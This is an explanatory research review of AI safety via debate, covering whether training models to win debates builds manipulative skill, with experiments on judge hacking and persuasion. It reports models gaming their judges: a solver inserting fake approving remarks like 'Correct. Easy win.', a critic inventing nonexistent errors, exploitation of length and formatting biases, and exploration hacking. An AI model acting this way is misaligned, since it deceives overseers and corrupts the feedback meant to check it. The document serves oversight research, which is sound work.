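# Does training AI debaters build transferable persuasive and manipulative skill?

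## How AI debate training works, and the case on each side

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions that people cannot easily check. Two copies of a model argue in front of a judge, the judge picks a winner, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that it wins more often. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address what researchers now call scalable oversight, the problem of how people can give accurate feedback to a system that knows more than they do. Irving and colleagues hoped that an opponent of equal ability would point out flaws that a judge would miss alone. The paper also raises an obvious problem with the method, which is that it rewards a model for convincing someone.

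### The game

At the start of a round, both copies see a question. Each states an answer, and their answers may be the same. The copies, usually named Alice and Bob in papers, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

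Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose it. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to compare every beach and flight, because one line of argument between two strong debaters stands in for the whole tree of possible arguments. Similarly, an amateur can guess which of two Go professionals is better by watching a single game and counting the score.

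Training uses self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs. One network plays both debaters, and the algorithm makes winning moves more likely and losing moves less likely. As one debater improves, the other faces a harder opponent and has to improve too. After training, a user can take the model's opening answer without running the debate.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which one model was trained in two roles. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. As Alice, the model solves a mathematics problem, and as Bob, it criticises the solution. A weaker judge model, which is not itself trained, votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. Alice's reward, r, is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75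 and Bob gets 0.25. Both roles update the same weights, the numbers in the network that determine its behaviour. The team had an answer key but used it only to measure the results. In debate training, the reward came entirely from the judge, apart from penalties for bad formatting and excess length.

### Consultancy, and debates without training

Without Bob, the setup is called consultancy, the usual comparison for debate. A single consultant argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions, but nobody argues back. In the standard version, experimenters assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used this version, alongside several others, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They meant it to mimic a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in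 which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to get high ratings.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to believe a chatbot is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, summarised in *Confirmation bias* (2025), stronger consultants made judges less accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), a study of COVID-19 claims, found that consultancy tended to raise people's confidence whether or not they were right.

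Training a model on debates is also different from running a debate between finished models. Most of the early experiments did the latter. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues made about five million model calls across nine tasks without changing a single weight, and they say plainly that this gives no direct evidence about debate as a training method. Prompting a finished model to argue reveals the persuasive skill it already has. Only training can add to it. (A separate line of work also uses the word "debate" for several models swapping answers and taking a majority vote. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, set that apart from debate before a judge, and the worry about persuasion mostly concerns the version with a judge.)

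### The worry

Debate training rewards debaters for winning the judge's approval, which matches the truth only when the judge is right. If the judge regularly favors a confident tone, length or flattery, training reinforces these along with sound argument. Over many rounds, this becomes a search for the judge's weaknesses. Nobody can filter out the undeserved wins afterwards, because the method is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

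Irving and colleagues titled one section of their paper "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" and conceded there that training a model to be as convincing as possible sounds similar to training it to deceive. In another section, they consider a misaligned system that could persuade a person to do something dangerous through text alone. They also discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other may have no effective reply.

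A less dramatic version of the worry, which seems at least as serious, is that the theoretical case for debate concerns optimal play, and no real training run reaches it. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to the optimum would also try to be honest, but called this hope "far from a solid argument". They describe a cycle in which both debaters learn honesty, forget how to point out lies, and then lose for a while to a copy that has started lying again. Because only winning counts, a debater that is behind may also do best by gambling on a misleading claim. During such periods, training strengthens deception even if honesty would win in the end.

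Human judges do have biases that debaters could learn to exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side's speeches used anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. These devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), and the researchers had given them to the accusers of innocent suspects as often as to the accusers of culprits. The title is stronger than these results support. Of the manipulated debates, the team kept only those that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges. More importantly, they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not respond to the tricks. The experiment shows that such tricks work on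 people reading a debate, but it leaves open whether they would still work against an opponent trained to call them out, which is the question debate's defenders care about.

### The defence

The case for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a story consistent with every fact the judge might check, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction. Suppose two debaters can see a photograph and the judge cannot. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat and points to a green eye. Bob says that it shows a dog and that the green patch is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the patch. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. According to *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, honest players tended to win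 informal games of this kind, even though the players usually limited how fast the judge could demand information, to give the liar a fair chance.

Alice's method here is truth-dependent persuasion, meaning that it works much better for a true claim than for a false one. Pointing to a checkable error is truth-dependent, but the effect of sounding like an expert depends little, if at all, on whether the claim is true. Defenders of debate can grant that training makes models more persuasive, because they expect the opponent to make truth-dependent techniques the ones that win.

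The 2018 paper includes a small demonstration of debate. Two players took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that saw nothing else, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. When the players chose the six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time if the lying player had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if that player could change its answer during the game. The players could not fake pixels, which made the judge's task easier than it would be in a debate in ordinary language.

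Irving and colleagues reply that Bob can beat a manipulative Alice by pointing out what she is trying to do, and that short statements leave little room for a trick to work before he speaks. Early successes might also show up in the statistics, for instance as a debater who always wins when going first. They admit that this statistical check fails if the first success is the one that matters. The argument also needs debaters of matched strength, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Self-play keeps the debaters at least roughly matched.

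Irving and colleagues argue against replacing the contest with a reward for both debaters being honest, because nobody has a definition of honesty to put into the reward, and because two debaters who gain together could agree on a consistent pair of lies. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) does describe cooperative training, in which two agents share the goal of producing safe responses without refusing too much. But that goal was set in advance, and debate is for cases where the judge cannot recognise the right answer.

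Finally, defenders of debate training reply that ordinary reinforcement learning also teaches systems to game their reward. This defence is limited, since the danger remains even if both methods share it, and fooling a person through argument could well be a more worrying skill than gaming a scoring program. But debate training should be compared with what developers already do, which is train models on human approval with no opponent present. The open question is whether debate training produces more manipulation than that.

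### When lying pays

The incentive to lie can depend heavily on whether anyone rebuts the lie. As an invented example, suppose a false argument convinces the judge 80% of the time unanswered and 30% of the time after a good rebuttal, while a duller, honest argument convinces the judge 60% of the time unanswered. A consultant that can choose its answer and faces no rebuttal would convince the judge more often by lying, so training would push it towards the lie.

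In a debate where both sides choose their answers, a debater that lies to the judge while its opponent tells the truth wins 30% of the time. Had it told the truth as well, two equal copies would have defended the same answer and each would have won half. If the opponent lies, lying too gives an even match, while telling the truth and rebutting wins 70%. Honesty pays better in both cases. Now let the rebuttal fail, so that the false argument still convinces the judge 80% of the time after Bob has answered it:

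| Invented chance of winning | Opponent tells the truth | Opponent lies |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal works: tell the truth | 50% | 70% |
| Rebuttal works: lie | 30% | 50% |
| Rebuttal fails: tell the truth | 50% | 20% |
| Rebuttal fails: lie | 80% | 50% |

The same training procedure now teaches the model to lie, as it will whenever a false argument survives rebuttal more than half the time. Bob may also miss the flaw and offer no rebuttal. The lie wins 30% of rounds when he rebuts it and 80% when he doesn't. If he misses the flaw in a fraction q of rounds, the lie's overall win rate is 0.3(1 − q) + 0.8q, or 0.3 + 0.5q, which exceeds one half once q exceeds 0.4. So even a strong rebuttal won't stop training from rewarding the lie if Bob finds it in fewer than six rounds out of ten.

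*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) describes a formal model with the same switch. Debaters commit to one of two answers, then supply evidence round by round to a judge who takes it at face value, ignoring that an interested party selected it. Given enough rounds, two debaters both state whichever answer is slightly easier to support, true or false, even when each would mildly prefer the judge to believe the other one. With three debaters, the outcome follows those mild preferences regardless of the evidence, so the reassuring finding that debaters state the truth when it is easier to support may not be very robust.

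### Who picks the sides

In the setup described so far, the debaters choose which answers to defend. Irving and colleagues thought this was important because both debaters may argue for the same answer, so there is "no adversary rewarded for fooling the human". That wording is a little generous to the proposal, since a debater who fools the judge still wins. But free choice means that neither debater has to lie, and if rebuttals work, false answers should become rare and the model should get little practice at defending them.

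Because sides are assigned, debaters keep practicing the defense of false answers. In the invented example, a debater told to defend the false answer wins 30% of the time with its usual argument. A more misleading version that wins 35% still loses most rounds, but it beats the debater's own average, so training reinforces it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report that Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters in roughly this way, with each one defending the wrong answer half the time.

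Researchers assign sides because doing so is useful for measurement. The 2018 digit experiment did it too, on the reasoning that honesty is the best strategy if the honest player beats any liar. Assigning sides makes sense as a test, but it looks much worse as a way to train a model that will later talk to people.

Assigning sides also makes debate look better in comparisons with consultancy, because a consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time is an easy baseline to beat. Elasky and colleagues avoid this by letting one model propose its own answer and a second decide whether to agree. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested consultants that chose their own answers, and found that they convinced the judge equally often whether they had chosen rightly or wrongly. With an opponent present, judges were slightly worse at accepting right choices but much better at rejecting wrong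 ones. This gives some support to the defence of debate, though the evidence again comes from finished models.

The 2026 Google DeepMind design falls between the two arrangements. Alice picks her own answer, but Bob's reward is always 1 − r. When Alice is right, Bob can earn more only if the judge rejects her correct solution, which makes him the kind of adversary that the design in the 2018 paper was meant to exclude. In one version of the prompt, Bob's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but the reward still favored doing the opposite.

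Letting debaters choose their side also has a weakness, because they can choose whatever the judge wants to hear. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, recorded the stances of four models on 145 moral and opinion questions, then let the models pick a side after reading a description of a judge likely to disagree. The models frequently switched to the judge's side, but they rarely changed stance without the description. They won more often when defending their original stance, which fits the idea that sincere advocacy has an edge. But these questions have no answer key, so "sincere" here means consistent with the model's earlier responses, not true.

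### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Irving and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI research agent working inside an AI company. Its four main claims are that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, that playing well means mostly answering correctly, that the error rate stays low in use, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. Several of the conditions these claims depend on are meant to ensure that rebuttals are made and that they work.

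One condition is that the model does not hold back. A debater might avoid good counterarguments so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. The sketch needs evidence that the model has tried every rewarding strategy, but how to get that evidence is an open problem. Another condition rules out obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with realistic computing power. Under the usual rules, a dishonest debater can use one to force a draw. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a different game in which Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and Bob assigns each a probability. They count a protocol as successful only if Alice answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium of the game. The safety case also assumes stability,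 meaning that small changes in those probabilities do not overturn the final answer.

The condition most relevant to persuasion concerns the judge. Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random mistakes to average out over training, but not systematic ones, such as being swayed by claims that appeal to biases or emotions. They think good human judgement will be among the hardest parts to secure. They suggest letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be biased, and they exclude questions that depend on values. They also require continued training while the system is in use and a setting in which a few errors cannot do great damage. They say the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

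The sketch is also limited to an agent that does research in a sealed data centre. A second copy talks with the company's developers and needs a separate argument about persuasion and blackmail, which is left to others. Even a finished version of this safety case would not establish that a debate-trained model is safe to talk to.

Supporters and critics disagree on three questions. The first is whether a model that wins more debates also leads judges to more correct answers. The second is whether this holds in real training, where many rounds of optimisation can expose the judge's blind spots. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suspect that judge hacking, winning by exploiting the judge's errors, is the default unless designers restrict the players. The third is whether the skill transfers outside debate. A model might learn only the quirks of one particular judge, or it might learn ways of influencing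 people that it later uses in ordinary conversation, where no opposing debater can object.

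## Does a more persuasive debater lead judges to the truth?

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that judges picked the right answer more often when the debaters were better at winning. This is the best-known evidence that persuasive skill can help judges find the truth in debate. The models used, such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, are long out of date, but later researchers still borrow the design, and much of the disagreement about debate is about what the result measured.

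### Debates about a hidden story

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. They used science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words and kept only hard but clear questions. Every reader with unlimited time had answered these correctly, but fewer than half of those given 45 seconds had done so. In each debate, one debater argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not, to simulate a future in which an AI system knows more than its overseer.

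The researchers assigned each debater an answer. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote arguments of about 100 words at the same time, seeing only what the other had written in earlier rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations. For comparison, a consultant could write as many words in total as the two debaters combined.

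To get debaters of varying skill, the team used two methods that work on finished models. With best-of-N, a model writes N versions of its next argument. A second model, which hasn't seen the story either, estimates how likely each version is to win over the judge, and the highest scorer goes into the debate. With critique-and-refinement, a critic that has read the story writes several criticisms of a draft, a scorer picks the most helpful one, and the debater revises. Applying different amounts of each to four language models produced 20 debaters. No weights were trained for any of them. (In a side experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on human debaters' arguments. This improved it somewhat, but it did not enter the tournament.)

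The 20 debaters then played 40 matches over 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Opponents swapped answers and argued every question again, so that neither gained from drawing the easier side. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The judge was right more often when the debaters had done better in the tournament. The trend also appeared with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, although both were less accurate. More persuasive consultants, however, led to less accurate verdicts.

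With GPT-4-Turbo debaters choosing the best of 16 drafts, accuracy came out as follows:

| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The human judges were 21 paid workers, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions in the main test. People also judged less accurately when the debaters were weaker, though on a different set of questions. The researchers read the debates that people had misjudged and found that in 67% of them, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. That fits the optimistic reading, because a more skilled debater would have found the passage that settled the question.

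### What the ratings measure

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two players have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%. Each debater received an overall rating, one rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the incorrect one. When two copies debate each other, the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins. So the predicted accuracy is

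1 / (1 + 10^(−(correct rating − incorrect rating)/400)).

Only the gap between the two ratings appears in this formula. Accuracy rises when the true side improves by more than the false side, even if the false side has improved a great deal. An example with invented ratings shows how far apart the two can be:

| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rating when arguing the true side | 50 | 300 |
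| Rating when arguing the false side | −50 | 100 |
| Judge accuracy when copies debate | 64% | 76% |
| Liar's win rate against a fixed opponent rated 0 | 43% | 64% |

Judge accuracy correctly shows that the debater has become more useful in a debate between copies. But the debater has also become much better at defending falsehoods against anyone who has not improved alongside it, which judge accuracy doesn't measure. If its ratings for arguing the true and false answers both rose by 1,000 points, accuracy would not change, but the debater would beat the fixed opponent more than 99% of the time when arguing for the false answer.

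Something like this probably happened in the real tournament. The paper's appendix lists match results averaged over both sides, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 beat its unassisted version in 77.4% of debates. To average 77.4%, it must have won at least 54.8% of the debates in which it held the wrong answer, even if it won every debate in which it held the right one. The unassisted version should have won fewer than half of its wrong-side debates against a copy of itself, because Khan and colleagues found the correct side easier to argue. Choosing among 16 drafts therefore made the model a better advocate for wrong answers. By the same arithmetic, Claude 2.1 with critique-and-refinement, which beat the unassisted GPT-3.5-Turbo 86.5% of the time, won at least 73% of the debates in which it was wrong. The matches between GPT-4-Turbo debaters were too close to support this kind of inference.

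None of this contradicts the paper, which claims only that debaters became *relatively* better at arguing for the truth, but it does limit what we can infer from its result about manipulation. Debate needs the gap between skill at arguing for the truth and skill at arguing for falsehoods to widen if it is to work as oversight. When people later use a model without an opposing copy, however, its absolute skill at arguing for falsehoods matters.

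### Objections and replies

Some early readers complained that the title sounds like a general law, although the evidence came from one dataset, QuALITY. One suggested that "led" would be more accurate than "leads", and worried that people in AI governance might read only the title. Others thought this a minor issue because titles have to be short. The researchers agreed that QuALITY was narrow, and the published abstract now names it, but they kept the title.

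The complaint has some merit, because the team's earlier attempts on other tasks had mostly failed. On nine of ten standard benchmarks, GPT-4 did worse when judging debates between copies of itself, with no hidden text, than a single model did when answering directly. Claude 2 gained nothing from judging GPT-4 debaters. The researchers replied that they had spent only a few weeks on these tests and that the models of the time were probably too weak, either to judge well or to argue usefully about hard questions. One of them said he would count it against debate if a GPT-4 judge still gained nothing from debates between next-generation models on tasks where those models were much stronger.

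The verified quotations matter at least as much as the dataset. When the team removed them and left only free argument, judges became less accurate. When debaters could offer only quotations, judges were much more accurate than in the normal format. So the free argument, where debaters can use rhetoric, was on balance helping the wrong side. Khan and colleagues concede that without the checking program, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. They expect useful debates to rest on checkable evidence, such as trusted publications or experimental data. This requirement is sensible, but it means that persuasion helped judges find the truth in a setting where a program had already exposed the crudest lies.

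Another objection is that the debaters were biased toward honesty. Companies had already trained these models with human feedback, which tends to reward honesty, and the models often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. Concessions raise the judge's accuracy even if the judge is no good at spotting false arguments. To counter this, the team tuned their prompts to raise win rates instead of accuracy, and chose wrong answers that were easy to make plausible. They also tried a version of GPT-4 from before the feedback training, but it could not follow the rules of the debate. Some of the advantage of defending the right answer may therefore have come from the models' bias toward honesty, which training them to win would probably weaken.

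The consultancy results partly answer this question. Khan and colleagues suggest that optimisation gave more help to consultants defending wrong answers because the models were already good at defending right ones and had less room to improve there. The debaters were the same models with the same room to improve, yet the gap between them widened in favour of those defending right answers. This is some evidence that having an opponent made a difference.

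The judge in these experiments was also at a disadvantage only because it lacked information. In the main tournament, GPT-4-Turbo was both the judge and the strongest debater, so the judge could follow any argument once it had the relevant passage. A judge that cannot follow the reasoning has a harder task, which the paper lists among its limitations.

### Training the weights

Critics also pointed out that best-of-N is a weak form of optimisation. One of the researchers replied that it approximates a moderate amount of reinforcement learning, but agreed that real training could optimise much more strongly. Later in 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael tried such training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They kept the hidden QuALITY stories and assigned sides, but changed the weights of a small open model, Llama 3 8B.

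The model first imitated transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters, then debated itself. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, the debate continued from both, and the judge's final confidence determined each speech's score. Training made the higher-scoring speech more likely. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the team had tuned on people's verdicts, because the ordinary version sided with even untrained consultants 72% of the time. Khan's judge had agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, so the tuned judge provided a fairer test of consultancy.

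In a tournament between versions of the debater saved at different points in training, the fully trained version won 67% of its debates against the average debater and 82.5% against the model it started from. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, a small but statistically clear increase. Consultants trained in a similar way went from convincing the judge 36% of the time to about half the time, with no visible effect on accuracy.

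The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had at the start of training. The consultants appeared to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. Arnesen, Rein and Michael then showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Its rankings of the debaters had a correlation of 0.98 with the training judge's, compared with only 0.51 for the consultants. Some of what the consultants had learned apparently worked only on the judge used in training. This comes close to judge hacking, although the training judge's accuracy didn't fall.

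The results give less support to the theory that debate helps because debaters rebut each other. The judge was right 75% of the time when it read side-by-side speeches from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's, compared with 77% for debate and 68% for a single consultant. It was also as accurate after debates with one speech per side, which left no chance for rebuttal, as after longer ones. Most of the gain seems to have come from the judge seeing evidence for both answers. An opponent may still have helped during training by making empty speeches look bad in comparison.

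The Elo arithmetic also suggests that the model became more convincing when arguing the false side. A win rate of 82.5% corresponds to a lead of about 270 points, while a rise in accuracy from, say, 73% to 77% corresponds to the gap between the true and false sides widening by fewer than 40. The comparison is rough because the team decided each win on the judge's average confidence over both sides, which exaggerates differences in skill. Still, so large a gain would be hard to explain if the model had improved only when arguing the true side.

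Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, optimised a debater's prompts without changing its weights. They began with 35 prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, the prompts competed in debates about hidden QuALITY stories, the worse half was removed, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. In one run, the prompts' Elo ratings had a correlation of 0.892 with judge accuracy on new questions. That run used only ten questions, and one family consisted of prompts that the team had deliberately evolved to perform badly, which probably inflates the correlation.

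Their more interesting result for manipulation comes from a longer set of 100 questions, where rationality prompts led for most of the run but deception prompts overtook them in the last two generations. A single run with a small model can't establish a trend, but it shows why a positive relationship between winning and accuracy, measured under moderate optimisation, may not hold under further optimisation.

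### Without a hidden story

The finding has mostly not held on questions where the judge can see everything the debaters see. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues got results similar to Khan's on reading comprehension, but not on other tasks. According to *Inference only debate experiments using math problems*, which summarises their tests on science, logic and school mathematics, only one of four judges did better with debate than when answering alone, and more persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate. The same post describes a replication on mathematics problems with similar results.

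Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation based on experiments with code and logic problems. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. When these conditions weren't met, debate gave no benefit, and judges checked far less once a critic had spoken. Dropping the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference, which agrees with what Arnesen, Rein and Michael found. Weak judges may also do better with less conflict. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

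"Persuasive" can mean winning debates or writing arguments that are rated highly, and the two diverged in the 2025 experiments on moral and opinion questions. Carro and colleagues found that debaters won more often when defending their original stance. But when another model compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it rated the ones written against that stance as better, particularly for clarity and relevance.

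*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test with people. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and neither side had a hidden text. The judges included 507 people across several experiments, about half of whom began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started lower, so some of its improvement could be a drift back towards chance, and its members were still wrong about 42% of the time after the debate. Because the debater was the same throughout, the experiments don't test whether a more persuasive one would help people more.

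Weaker models made less reliable judges. When judges were given no beliefs in their instructions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The team also planted true or false beliefs through the judges' instructions. Debate then made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when the belief was true and less accurate when it was false, though Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its own false beliefs. This matters for training because a training run needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so the judge will usually be a model.

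## What debaters learn under reinforcement learning

Judge hacking, in which a model gets better at getting the judge's approval but not at the task, can happen without a debate or an obvious trick. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school arithmetic, mostly with larger models as judges. The judges saw each problem and solution but no answer key. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The trained model got all three numbers right but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the solution.

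Any judge makes some mistakes like this, so researchers check whether they become more common with training. In one of Wang's setups, the judge accepted 69% of the model's answers to new problems before training and 90% afterwards, while the share that were correct went from 61% to 59%. The model could improve, since its accuracy rose by about 5 points when Wang rewarded it for correct answers instead. The results were worse with weaker judges. After training, one accepted practically every answer from a model whose accuracy had fallen from 33% to 2%.

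Counting how often the judge is right can hide the problem, because a judge that accepts everything still looks good when most answers are correct. Kenton and colleagues therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the verdicts match the truth perfectly and about 0 when they are no better than guesses. Let TP and FP be the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FN and TN the numbers of right and wrong answers that it rejects. The coefficient is

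(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

In this invented example, a solver gives 100 answers, and 70 of them are always right:

| Invented example | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Solver's average reward | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Solver has learned to fool the judge | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
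| Critic has learned to fool the judge | 7 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The solver's reward rises when the solver fools the judge and falls when the critic does, but the coefficient drops in both cases. Calculating the coefficient requires an answer key, so these experiments use mathematics and programming. A developer would have no answer key for the questions that debate is meant for, and would see only the reward.

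### The Google DeepMind experiment

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the solver Alice and the critic Bob were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them by itself. The debating model started slightly below that rate but soon passed it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training. The team compared debate with two setups that left out Bob, one in which the same judge assessed Alice and one in which a program checked her answers against the key.

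On problems kept out of training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% for Alice alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Replacing the judge with the answer key was therefore worth 4.7 points, and adding Bob was worth 2.1. Debate recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Two points is a small gain, and the team considers what happened after the peak more important. When Alice trained alone, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts steadily got worse. With Bob present, the verdicts stayed sound for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, so a method that doesn't deteriorate is worth a lot.

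The comparison calls for some caution because the team pooled three runs of Alice alone and four debate runs with different settings, and had only one run with the answer key. Debate training also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so slower training could account for some of the delay in judge hacking. Slower training would explain the plateau less well, since Alice seems to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through and her accuracy then held up.

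Transcripts from Alice's training without Bob show more clearly what he prevented. One problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch if a secretary always types the letter on top of the pile and has typed letter 8 of 9 before lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 would come next and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 already or might get to it later. Alice's solution also included imaginary approving remarks from Bob and the judge, and the comment "Correct. Easy win." The real judge accepted it. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such impersonations. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

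With Bob in the game, Alice did not develop this habit, though she still took shortcuts. Bob learned to make both good and bad criticisms. In one debate, he spotted that Alice's minimum depended on a value the variables could never reach, and the judge ruled against her. In another, Alice correctly solved a problem about logarithms, but Bob said she was wrong and cited a contradiction that didn't exist. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed his objection. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

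These results depended on keeping Bob's critiques between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed, which is why they suspect that judge hacking is the default. Even with the limits, Bob used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge find a catastrophic flaw, although the judge was instructed to ignore persuasive language.

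People may not be much better protected. Liu and colleagues showed human judges debates about detective stories, in which extra length was one of the devices used. Of the 194 comments they analysed from judges of manipulated debates, 13 mentioned a bias. Those 13 judges sided with the manipulative debater about as often as judges who noticed nothing wrong (62% and 64%). The group is small, but the result gives little reason to think that noticing a trick is enough to resist it.

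### Models told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. She complied at first, sometimes clumsily, as in one solution that included the line "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, Alice stopped complying, and accuracy recovered to roughly its usual peak, with or without Bob. The team guesses that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. They call this a relatively mild test, and it is, because training can probably override an instruction in a prompt more easily than a goal that a model has already learned.

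In other runs, the team instructed Bob to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. They used a weakened judge, with its hidden reasoning switched off and its verdicts limited to fewer than 50 words. Despite training, Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept believing him, although Alice's accuracy improved about as much as usual. So reinforcement learning removed dishonesty only from the role in which it lost.

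Winning honestly seems to be hard for Bob. In a further test, the team kept Alice fixed and used the answer key to reward Bob. Bob learned to classify her solutions correctly when rewarded for that, but made slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts were too noisy. Bob's bad arguments therefore don't come only from an inability to recognise a right answer.

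Learning to please the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. The gap between rewards on training problems and on new problems was smaller when rewards came from the judge than from the answer key, especially with fewer training problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

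### Critics that attacked every solution

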